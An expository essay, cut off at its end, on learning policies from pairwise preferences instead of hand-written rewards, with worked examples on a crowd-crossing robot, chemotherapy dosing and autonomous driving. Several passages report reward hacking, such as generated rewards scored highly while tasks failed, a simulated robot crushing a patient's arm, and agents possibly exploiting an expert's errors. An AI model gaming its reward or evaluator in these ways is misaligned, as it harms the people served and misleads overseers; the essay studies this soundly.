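# Learning policies from an expert's pairwise preferences instead of a hand-written reward, where safety matters

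## Rewards, policies and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, called a reward, that scores what it has just done, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. Someone has to write the rule that produces these rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write it well. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the program instead learns from an expert's judgements about which of two examples of behaviour is better. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes this feedback as indicating relative value, whereas a reward indicates absolute value. The approach is especially attractive where a program's mistakes can injure people, because a badly chosen reward can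 lead to such mistakes.

### A robot crossing a room

One example is a wheeled robot that must cross a busy room without hitting anyone. Its control program is the agent, and everything else, including the people, is the environment. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies almost exactly this task, in simulation and on a small real robot, the TurtleBot4.

The state is a description of the situation at one moment. Here it contains the robot's size, velocity, heading and distance from its goal, and each pedestrian's size, velocity, relative position and distance. The robot cannot observe where each pedestrian intends to go. An action is what the agent does next, in this case a pair of numbers for forward speed and turning rate. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, because people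 do not walk predictably. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run of a policy, and a segment is a short piece of that record.

A reward is a number attached to each step. Chen and colleagues recount how designers have written rewards for this task. Early versions paid for arriving, penalised collisions and uncomfortable closeness, and gave zero the rest of the time, which left the agent with little to learn from. Later versions also paid for getting nearer the goal, and this could produce unnatural or short-sighted driving. The return adds the rewards up along a trajectory:

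$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory of $H$ steps, $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Since a policy $\pi$ can produce many trajectories, the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$.

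An invented example shows how much a robot's behavior can depend on the numbers the designer chooses. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving, there is a penalty of 3 for bumping into someone, every other step earns zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. A robot that waits for people to pass and arrives at step 40 gets a return of about 1.29. A robot that bumps into someone at step 10 and arrives at step 20 gets 3.58 minus 1.80, or about 1.79, so the run with the collision has the higher return. With a penalty of 5, the second robot gets only 0.59, and waiting has the higher return. The switch happens at a penalty of roughly 3.8, a number no designer would arrive at by thinking about how much a collision hurts people. Someone who watched recordings of the two runs could pick the better one without choosing a penalty.

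### Show, compare, update

Learning from comparisons is a loop between an agent and an expert. It starts with trajectories from existing recordings or from a first, usually poor, policy. The expert is shown two of them and asked which is better; the request is called a query and the answer a pairwise preference. The learner updates on the answer, the new policy produces new trajectories, and the expert compares a few of these. This repeats until the behaviour is good enough. With the robot, the expert might watch one run in which it squeezes between two people and arrives in nine seconds, and another in which it waits and arrives in fourteen, and pick the slower one. She gives no score or explanation, so the learner has to work out which of the many states and actions made the difference.

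Wirth and colleagues separate algorithms that update the policy directly from those that first learn a stand-in for the expert, such as a numerical score for behaviour, and then search for a policy that does well by it. A learned score can evaluate new runs without another query to the expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on a version in which the agent keeps practising against the current score while the expert answers queries at her own pace. Other systems go through the loop only once, using a fixed set of trajectories and judgements.

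The crowd-crossing study works in that one-pass way, but it compares segments using rules written by Chen and colleagues instead of a person's judgements. A segment without a collision is always preferred to one with a collision. If they tie on collisions, the one with more progress towards the goal is preferred, and time spent dangerously close to pedestrians slightly changes the strength of the preference. Designers then don't have to decide how many seconds a collision is worth. They still have to decide what matters and in what order, so part of the specification problem moves from the reward to the ranking rules.

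A more common substitute for a person is a simulated expert, a program that answers each query using a numerical reward hidden from the learner. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most preference research in robotics uses such a reward because real human judgements cost too much. It also lets researchers check whether the learner has recovered a known objective. But a simulated expert does not get tired, and its answers are consistent unless researchers build in errors, so good results with one are weaker evidence that a method will work with people.

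### What each kind of feedback asks of the expert

Other ways to teach an agent without writing a reward differ a good deal in what they require of the expert. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a comparison as a verdict on two segments: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. The expert only has to recognise the better run. She need not know how to drive the robot, and if she sees whole runs, she need not predict anything. Deciding whether the robot should brake or turn left at a given instant would be harder, because she would have to predict the outcome of each choice. For this reason, Wirth and colleagues regard comparisons of single actions as demanding and comparisons of trajectories as arguably the least demanding kind.

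A numerical rating judges one run at a time, say from 1 to 10. The expert must apply the scale consistently, so that a run rated 7 on Monday would still get a 7 on Friday, after the expert has seen much better ones. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an expert judging a single run has nothing to measure it against, whereas in a comparison each run is a reference point for the other. Ratings do contain more information, because a ranking can be derived from them, but the grades can't be recovered from pairwise preferences alone. Wirth and colleagues doubt, though, that experts can convey the extra information reliably.

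In a demonstration, the expert does the task herself, here by steering the robot across the room. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy her actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain them, then trains a policy on that reward. Both methods need someone who can perform the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations do not uniquely determine the underlying reward, that the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, an expert who steers quickly and close to people may still want an autonomous robot to keep its distance.

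In step-by-step correction, the expert improves on the agent's own attempt. She either supplies a better version of a flawed run afterwards or intervenes during the run by taking the controls or pushing the robot onto a better course. Both require her to know what would have been better at that point. Intervening also requires her to watch the run as it happens, but it may let her prevent harm. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a system for a Franka robot arm treats each human intervention as a preference signal and uses it to guide exploration on three real manipulation tasks. Correction overlaps with comparison, since the expert in effect prefers the corrected run to the original.

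Comparisons are easy for the expert partly because they convey so little. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider them a very limited channel. They imagine the owners of a household robot who would rather show it where things go or comment on what it just did. The 2025 experiments on multiple feedback types give this view some support. Across ten simulated environments, comparisons of segments were generally not the most effective feedback, and scores or preferences attached to clusters of similar situations usually worked better. However, a program generated all of the feedback. Scoring an abstract cluster of situations is as easy for a program as comparing two runs, but it is probably harder for a person.

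### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies with a high expected return where it is important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers safety during learning (avoiding harm while the agent is still trying things out), safety of the learned policy (avoiding harm once it is in use), or both. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent definition that requires both.

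An agent can train safely without learning a safe policy, and vice versa. A robot that repeatedly bumps into people during training may still learn a flawless policy, while one that learns only from recordings, without hurting anyone, may hit someone once it is deployed. In the data that Chen and colleagues used for training, 23.6% of runs ended in a collision, which was harmless because the pedestrians were simulated. But those pedestrians followed a fixed collision-avoidance rule, so how the policy behaves around real people depends on how closely they resemble the simulated ones.

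Exploration is the main source of danger during learning. García and Fernández note that most exploration methods ignore how risky an action is, and that random exploration can bring the agent into states where it damages itself or injures others. Replacing rewards with comparisons does not remove this problem. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) warns that learning from preferences on a live robot may expose users or hardware to unsafe behaviour early on.

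With the finished policy, a good average can hide a rare disaster. García and Fernández reproduce a small example from Heger in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$, while another has $310 + 2\gamma$ on both counts. The usual objective selects the first, giving up 266 points in the worst case for one point on average. Designers who dislike that bargain can measure harm separately. They define a cost for each step, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and ask for the highest expected return subject to a constraint:

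$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of costs and $d$ is the limit. This still permits some collisions whenever $d$ is above zero. A stricter constraint has to hold at every single step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such hard constraints as challenging for learning, and say that engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

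### From robot rankings to language models

Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning at the same European conference in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an expert rank a robot's whole policies. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) used qualitative feedback to train an agent to rank its available actions. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to turn comparisons of short segments into a reward for each step. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) counts this as the method's first use of a deep network, and credits such networks with making harder robotic tasks and Atari games feasible. Developers of language models then adopted the approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People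 choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model trains against it. Kaufmann and colleagues also use the name for methods that learn from other kinds of human feedback. By 2026 developers were using other training signals alongside human comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes human comparisons as the signal for making models helpful and harmless, and calls rewards from checkable outcomes, such as code passing its tests, the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies as judge. Robotics research from the same year includes the crowd-crossing robot and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the learner also receives the reasons for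 each preference and the resulting reward supplements a task reward.

### The case for replacing the reward

The argument for replacing a hand-written reward with an expert's comparisons, in tasks where safety matters, has five premises, and all of them must hold. For example, an expert with perfect judgement can't help if the learner needs more answers than she has time to give, and even an excellent policy isn't worth training if people are seriously injured in the process.

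1. In safety-sensitive tasks the right reward numbers are hard to give. The robot's collision penalty is a mild case. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a medical study that scored the death of a patient at −60.

2. Experts can compare what they cannot score. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, give the example of robot swarms, where an expert can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour but can often still rank what the robots do. This is a claim about people, so experiments with simulated experts cannot establish it.

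3. Comparisons carry enough information to pick a good policy. The bar is lower than it looks, because the learner does not have to recover the expert's true reward. As Wirth and colleagues observe, any reward function that leads to the same optimal policy will do.

4. The number of comparisons needed is affordable. That so many roboticists use a simulated expert to save money is a reason not to take this for granted.

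5. The resulting learning process and the resulting policy are safe. These are two claims, and neither follows from the other premises. The expert can condemn a collision only if she sees one, or something close to one, and that collision has to come from somewhere. Her judgement is also fallible, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that an agent may learn to exploit her errors.

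## Why the right reward numbers are hard to give

The score of −60 for a patient's death comes from a simulated cancer trial. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, wanted to see whether reinforcement learning could find better chemotherapy schedules than a fixed monthly dose. They describe a patient by two state variables: tumour size $M$, and toxicity $W$, which measures how far the patient's general health has declined. Once a month, for six months, the policy chooses a dose $D$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest acceptable dose. The state then changes like this:

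$$M_{t+1} = M_t + 0.15\max(W_t, W_0) - 1.2(D_t - 0.5)$$
$$W_{t+1} = W_t + 0.1\max(M_t, M_0) + 1.2(D_t - 0.5)$$

$M_0$ and $W_0$ are the values at the start of treatment. In a month, a full dose reduces the tumour by 0.6 and raises toxicity by 0.6, while no dose does the reverse. A tumour that reaches zero never returns.

The risk of death depends on the sum of the two variables. The hazard, or death rate, is $\lambda = \exp(\mu_0 + W + M)$, and if it stays constant over a month, the chance of dying in that month is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$. With $\mu_0 = -4$, the value Fürnkranz and colleagues used when they adopted the problem, this chance is about 5% when the sum is 1 and 31% when it is 3. A dose raises toxicity by as much as it shrinks the tumour, so no dose lowers the sum in the month the patient receives it. The benefit comes later, mostly from eliminating a small tumour and then letting the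 patient recover. One simulated patient received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, was free of the tumour in the third month, and received almost no drug after that.

Zhao and colleagues built their reward from eight scores and four thresholds, each of the thresholds a change of 0.5 up or down:

| What happens during the month | Score |
|---|---|
| The patient dies (nothing else then counts) | −60 |
| The tumour is gone | +15 |
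| The tumour shrinks by at least 0.5 | +5 |
| The tumour grows by at least 0.5 | −5 |
| The tumour changes by less than 0.5 | 0 |
| Toxicity falls by at least 0.5 | +5 |
| Toxicity rises by at least 0.5 | −5 |
| Toxicity changes by less than 0.5 | 0 |

Zhao's team explain that they gave death a high penalty because overall survival is the main outcome of interest in most late-stage trials. That justifies a large number, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 60 rather than 30 or 600. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Zhao's team noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results. In their own article, Zhao's team are more cautious, calling the effect of changing the numbers "unclear" and asking for further research.

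The reward did produce a decent policy. Zhao and colleagues trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients who had received random doses, then compared it with ten constant doses, using 200 new patients for each treatment. The probability of surviving all six months was 0.44 with the learned policy and at most 0.377 with a constant dose. So somewhat arbitrary numbers can be good enough to beat a fixed dose. But they did not train policies on other scores, so we can't tell from this experiment whether −60 was a good choice or whether almost any large penalty would have worked.

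The scores can also rank a patient who dies above one who survives. Zhao and colleagues describe the 15 as a bonus for a cure, but as written the formula adds it for every month that ends without a tumour. A patient whose tumour disappears in the first month after a heavy dose, but who dies in the sixth, has a return of 10 (five bonuses of 15, minus 5 for toxicity and 60 for death). A patient who is alive after six months with a stable tumour and stable health has a return of 0. Hardly any doctor would rank the two courses that way, but the problem is easy to miss when reading the table.

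### The price of a death

Like the robot's collision penalty, the penalty for death has a tipping point. In an invented case, a doctor has to choose between two doses. After the low dose, tumour size and toxicity add up to 1.3 and the patient has a 2% risk of dying. After the high dose they add up to 0.9 and the risk is 5%. (The simulation would not produce these figures, because there the sum alone determines the risk.) Suppose the reward is minus the sum, with a further penalty $P$ if the patient dies. The expected rewards are then

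$$\text{low dose: } -1.3 - 0.02P \qquad\qquad \text{high dose: } -0.9 - 0.05P$$

and they are equal when $0.03P = 0.4$, so when $P$ is about 13.3. With a penalty of 10 the high dose is better, by −1.4 to −1.5. With a penalty of 15 the low dose is better, by −1.6 to −1.65. Two doctors could agree that death is far worse than a large tumour, write down 10 and 15, and end up prescribing different treatments without either being able to show that the other's number is wrong.

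The penalty sets an exchange rate between deaths and the combined score for tumour and toxicity. Setting it at 13.3 means accepting three more deaths per hundred patients in return for 0.4 points less tumour and toxicity. Few people have a considered view on that trade, and the right number also depends on the units. If the scale for tumour and toxicity were doubled, the switch would come at 26.7. A very high penalty still implies a trade. At 600, the reward would rule out the high dose even if it added only 0.07 percentage points to the risk of death, and many patients accept larger risks than that for a treatment that makes them feel better.

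### Ranking courses of treatment instead

In 2012 Fürnkranz and colleagues used the same kind of simulated patient but replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two six-month courses of treatment. If the patient survives one course and dies during the other, the first is better. If the patient dies during both, the rule does not rank them. If the patient survives both, one course is better only when it is lower on at least one of two measures, the highest toxicity during the six months and the tumour size at the end, and no higher on the other. When one course leaves a smaller tumour but causes more toxicity, the rule does not rank the two, so it gives only a partial order.

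They trained on 1,000 simulated patients, drawing initial tumour size and toxicity at random between 0 and 2, and allowed four doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. To compare two doses in a given state, the program simulated ten pairs of treatment courses. In each pair, one course started with each dose, and both then followed the current policy. The program recorded a preference only if a sign test, which checks whether a win count that lopsided could easily arise by chance, was significant at the 10% level. Logistic regression, fitted separately for each pair of doses, then turned these preferences into a ranking of doses for any state. The top-ranked dose in each state defined the next policy. The program repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing much, or for at most ten rounds.

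Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the learned policy on 200 new simulated patients, comparing it with six-month treatment at each of the four constant doses and with a policy that picked doses at random. The learned policy had the lowest death rate, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. No policy beat another on both average toxicity and tumour size. However, assigning each patient to one of the constant doses by lottery could beat the random policy on both measures, but could not beat the learned policy on both.

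This is good evidence that a program can learn a sensible dosing policy without anyone putting a price on death. It is not evidence that removing the price made the policy better, because Fürnkranz and colleagues did not include a policy trained on the −60 reward in the comparison. There was also no expert involved: the program applied the rule to simulated outcomes. (Akrour and colleagues later tested APRIL on a variant of the problem.)

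The way the program counts wins creates a further difficulty. In the invented case, suppose the high dose always leaves a smaller tumour and more toxicity. Then the rule cannot rank two courses if the patient survives both, so only deaths affect the count. The low dose wins 4.9% of the pairs and loses 1.9%, so it comes out ahead without anyone having to choose $P$. But ten pairs would contain fewer than one ranked comparison on average, and the program would usually record nothing. Now suppose instead that the high dose is better on both measures whenever the patient lives. It wins 95% of the pairs, and the program will nearly always learn to prefer it, although it kills more than twice as many patients. That may or may not be the right choice, but the program counts a death as one lost comparison, no worse than losing on a slightly larger tumour, and so implicitly sets how much a death matters.

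### How often designers get it wrong

Chemotherapy involves hard ethical choices, but rewards can be hard to write even where people agree on what they want. In driving, for example, nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it into a crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return of two simple trajectories: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

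Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. Suppose that parking scores 0, arriving scores 1 and crashing scores −9. Nine successful trips then make up for one crash, so driving scores better on average than parking for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving would score better than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it could be off by a factor of a hundred without changing the conclusion.

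Designers have a practical reason for such lenient penalties. If the collision penalty is heavy, an agent that drives badly at first may learn not to move at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. They argue that designers often use the same numbers both to define good driving and to make learning easier, and that these purposes can conflict. In at least 13 of the 19 publications, designers added rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. In one, they penalised lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

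All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. The practice is also common outside driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a very small task. An agent on a grid should spend as little time hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose four numbers for the reward, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

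Sixteen of the 30 chose numbers that failed to describe the task in at least one layout of the grid. One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under them is to drink forever. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, while a trip to the food risks leaving it hungry and thirsty on the way back. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants scored how good each situation was without considering how the scores would add up over time. The repeated reward for a vanished tumour looks like a similar mistake.

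Trial and error also led many participants to fit the reward to their own training set-up. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that, with some standard algorithm, performed much better than the one they submitted. A one-hour session on a toy task is weak evidence of how experienced engineers would do with weeks to spend, but real tasks also have many more numbers to get wrong.

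Language models can now write and revise rewards automatically. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these rewards typically score far better than ones written by people. However, high scores don't always mean good behaviour. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from two such systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands. About 10% of Eureka's rewards and 5% of URDP's led the agent to earn a high reward while failing the task. A further 21% of Eureka's and 13% of URDP's gave the agent no useful signal, a problem that is at least easy to notice.

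*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the benchmark's hand-written reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In walking and crawling tasks for humanoid robots, nine of 67 learned policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned comparable rewards. Better search alone therefore can't solve the problem, because it may only find more effective ways to score well on a bad reward.

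The human part of that study was small, with two of the researchers as raters, but it suggests that comparisons may not fix this problem. In the assistive tasks, the researchers' ratings of whether the robot had done its job correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36). Contact force is hard to see on video, so an expert comparing two recordings of the scratching robot might well choose the one in which it crushes the arm, unless she also sees the force readings.

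### Who should choose the trade-off, and how

The rule for chemotherapy, like the ranking rules for the crowd-crossing robot, contains value judgements. Fürnkranz and colleagues put survival for six months above any reduction in suffering, which some terminally ill patients would reject. Their rule also treats death in the first month the same as death in the sixth, and it counts the worst month of toxicity rather than the total. A doctor can read these judgements and argue with them, but she can't tell what changing a reward from −60 to −40 would do to a patient's treatment without training a new policy. A more serious weakness is that the rule leaves open the hard choice between a smaller tumour and less toxicity. An expert who compares courses of treatment that differ in this way makes that choice herself, so her answers contain the trade-off that the designer would otherwise have had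 to write down.

A designer could also limit the risk of death instead of assigning it a penalty. In the invented case, a policy that minimises tumour size and toxicity subject to a risk of at most 3% gives the low dose, and with a limit of 5% it gives the high dose. Someone still has to pick the limit, but doctors can compare 3% with the risks of existing treatments, and a patient can say whether she would accept it. When there is one main harm and it is easy to measure, a limit is easier to discuss than a penalty of 13.3, which weakens the case for learning everything from comparisons. A limit on the risk of death doesn't settle how to weigh tumour size against toxicity, and limiting several harms would require a number for each. Some methods learn the limits from preferences.

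Another possibility is to ask the patients. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, give each patient a questionnaire at every stage of treatment and estimate from the answers how much she cares about efficacy compared with toxicity. The patient never has to state a weight. She might rate how far she agrees with certain statements or how important certain activities are to her, and a statistical model infers a hidden preference $H$. The method then chooses treatments to maximise the sum, over all stages, of

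$$U = \Phi(H)\,F + \bigl(1 - \Phi(H)\bigr)\,S$$

where $F$ is efficacy, $S$ is the toxicity outcome, scored so that higher is better, and $\Phi$ converts the preference into a weight between 0 and 1. A patient with a weight of 0.75 cares three times as much about efficacy as about toxicity. The weight can change between stages. Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures, and gives up driving, to keep a clear head for college, then reverses the decision after moving to the suburbs.

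This addresses a fault that the −60 reward shares with a single expert's comparisons, which is that one set of values applies to every patient. But the method still combines efficacy and toxicity in a formula, which requires a common scale. Suppose one drug scores 0.8 on efficacy and 0.3 on toxicity, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7, where a higher toxicity score means less toxicity. A patient who puts a weight of 0.65 on efficacy gets the first drug. If the designer doubles the toxicity scale, the same patient with the same answers gets the second. Zhong and Wang have also tested the method only in simulations, so we don't yet know how well a questionnaire predicts what patients would choose when faced with the actual outcomes. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) avoid fixing the weights. Their algorithm works with several reward functions at once and finds every action that no other action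 dominates, which leaves the final choice open.

Finally, a designer could keep the hand-written reward and use comparisons to check it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, with the caveat that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes. A single comparison, between the parked car and the crash, was enough to show that seven of the driving rewards were wrong. But it doesn't show which numbers would be right, so the designer still has to adjust them by trial and error.

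## What a pairwise preference says and leaves unsaid

People seem to find comparing easier than scoring. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which relative judgements took less mental effort and varied less than absolute ones. But a comparison shows only which run is better, not how much better. The order is enough for some decisions, though usually not for decisions about risk.

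### Better, equal or impossible to rank

Fürnkranz and colleagues start from the relation $\tau \sqsupseteq \tau'$, meaning that trajectory $\tau$ is at least as good as $\tau'$. For any two trajectories there are then three possibilities:

- Strict preference: one is at least as good as the other, but not the reverse.
- Indifference: each is at least as good as the other.
- Incomparability: neither is at least as good as the other.

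Indifference and incomparability look the same to an observer, because in both cases the expert picks neither option. Slightly improving one option can tell them apart. Suppose a doctor can't choose between a treatment that leaves a small tumour but is highly toxic and one that leaves a large tumour but is less toxic. If she is indifferent, slightly reducing the toxicity of the first should make her prefer it, but if she finds the two incomparable, she will probably still be unable to choose.

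A reward function gives each trajectory a single real number as its return, so it produces a total order, in which every pair of trajectories is ranked or tied. An expert's preferences may form only a partial order, with some pairs unranked, as under the chemotherapy rule. A learner that fits a reward to such preferences will still rank those pairs, without evidence from the expert. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, let their subjects answer "same" or "can't tell", but excluded the "can't tell" answers from their analysis.

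### From runs to policies

An agent has to choose a policy, and chance then helps decide which trajectory it gets. The standard approach converts every trajectory into a return and averages. Without numbers there is nothing to average, so Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the probability distributions directly, using stochastic dominance. Policy $\pi$ is at least as good as policy $\pi'$ if, for every trajectory $\tau$,

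$$P_{\pi}(\text{a run at least as good as } \tau) \;\ge\; P_{\pi'}(\text{a run at least as good as } \tau)$$

In other words, whatever standard one sets for a trajectory, $\pi$ meets it at least as often as $\pi'$. For example, a robot that crosses the room quickly 60% of the time and slowly 40% of the time dominates one that always crosses slowly. The definition also works for partial orders on trajectories, using an extension that Massey proposed in 1987. Under some technical conditions it gives a consistent order on policies, but only a partial one, so there may be many policies that no other policy dominates.

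When the expert has ranked all the trajectories, one policy dominates another exactly when its average score is at least as high under every set of scores consistent with her ranking. This makes dominance a cautious test, because it leaves two policies unranked if their order depends on which of these scores are used.

### A one per cent chance of a crash

Suppose an expert always ranks a fast success above a slow success, and a slow success above a crash. Policy A always succeeds slowly. Policy B succeeds fast 99% of the time and crashes 1% of the time. Here are two sets of scores that fit everything the expert has said:

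| Scores for fast, slow and crash | Average for A | Average for B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | B |
| 1, 0.999, 0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | A |

Neither policy dominates the other, because B is more likely to produce a fast success and A is more likely to succeed at all. The choice depends on how the harm of a crash compares with the benefit of speed. The drop from a slow success to a crash is 9 times the gap between fast and slow under the first set of scores, and 999 times under the second. A is the better policy when this ratio exceeds 99.

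Asking the expert to compare more runs won't help, because there are only three kinds of outcome and she has already ranked them all. Knox and colleagues prove the same point with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Whether the prize is 9 or 11, winning ranks above safety and safety above losing, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. If each action had only one possible result, the problem would disappear, because the agent could aim for the highest-ranked run it can reach.

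Counting wins instead of assigning scores does not help either. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses no reward model and rewards each run for the share of comparisons it wins against other runs of the same policy. The goal is a minimax winner, a policy, possibly randomised, whose runs win at least half their comparisons with those of any other policy. Between A and B, the minimax winner is B, because a run of B beats a run of A 99% of the time. B would still be the winner if it crashed on 49% of its runs, because a disaster counts as just one lost comparison, as in the chemotherapy experiment.

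So a ranking of outcomes is not enough to decide how much risk to accept. This is a serious problem for the premise that comparisons carry enough information to pick a good policy, and it arises where safety matters most, when a rare but severe harm has to be weighed against a frequent small benefit.

### What the expert's mistakes reveal

Most learners estimate the missing strengths from how often the expert is inconsistent. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bewley and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

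$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)}{\beta}\right)}$$

where $\beta$, the temperature, sets how random the answers are. With $\beta = 1$, the expert prefers the better trajectory with probability 0.5 if the returns are equal, 0.73 if they differ by 1, 0.88 if they differ by 2 and 0.99 if they differ by 4.6. The learner searches for the reward that makes the expert's actual answers most probable.

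The model assumes that the expert has a hidden reward that adds up along each trajectory, so any two trajectories can be compared. It also assumes that her chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in returns and not, for instance, on how easy that difference is to see. Finally, it assumes that the temperature is the same for every query and that each answer is independent of the others.

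If these assumptions hold, we can infer how strong a preference is from how often the expert errs. Solving the formula for the difference in returns gives $\beta \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons that the better trajectory wins. If the expert picks fast over slow 73% of the time and slow over a crash 99% of the time, the differences are 1 and 4.6 in units of $\beta$. Since 4.6 is far below 99, the learner chooses B.

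For the learner to choose A, the second gap would have to be more than 99. The expert would then prefer a crash about once in $10^{43}$ comparisons, which is too rarely to measure. The method works better if she barely cares about speed. If she picks fast over slow only 51% of the time, the first gap is 0.04, and A becomes the better policy once she picks slow over a crash more than 98.1% of the time. But it takes about 10,000 answers to tell 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

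Suppose the expert compares a thousand slow runs with a thousand crashes and never makes a mistake. This rules out an error rate above about 0.3%, so the reward gap is probably at least 5.8. Larger gaps always fit the data slightly better, so there is no best estimate, and the gap the learner settles on depends on when training stops or how the designer penalizes extreme rewards. The more reliable the expert is about crashes, the less the learner can infer from her answers about how bad they are, and if it settles on a modest gap, it may badly underestimate the harm.

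Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a similar objection for language models. People nearly always choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore give the two improvements equal importance. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always find the language model its developer would most prefer, because the comparisons don't show how to trade off an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another.

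The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the errors. A common alternative replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. If the expert picks fast over slow 73% of the time and slow over a crash 99.99% of the time, the logistic curve makes the second gap about nine times the first, while the normal curve makes it about six times. Bewley and colleagues found that switching between such models made little difference in their aircraft-handling tasks. The choice matters mainly when one answer is nearly certain, as it is with crashes.

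### What unlimited answers could settle

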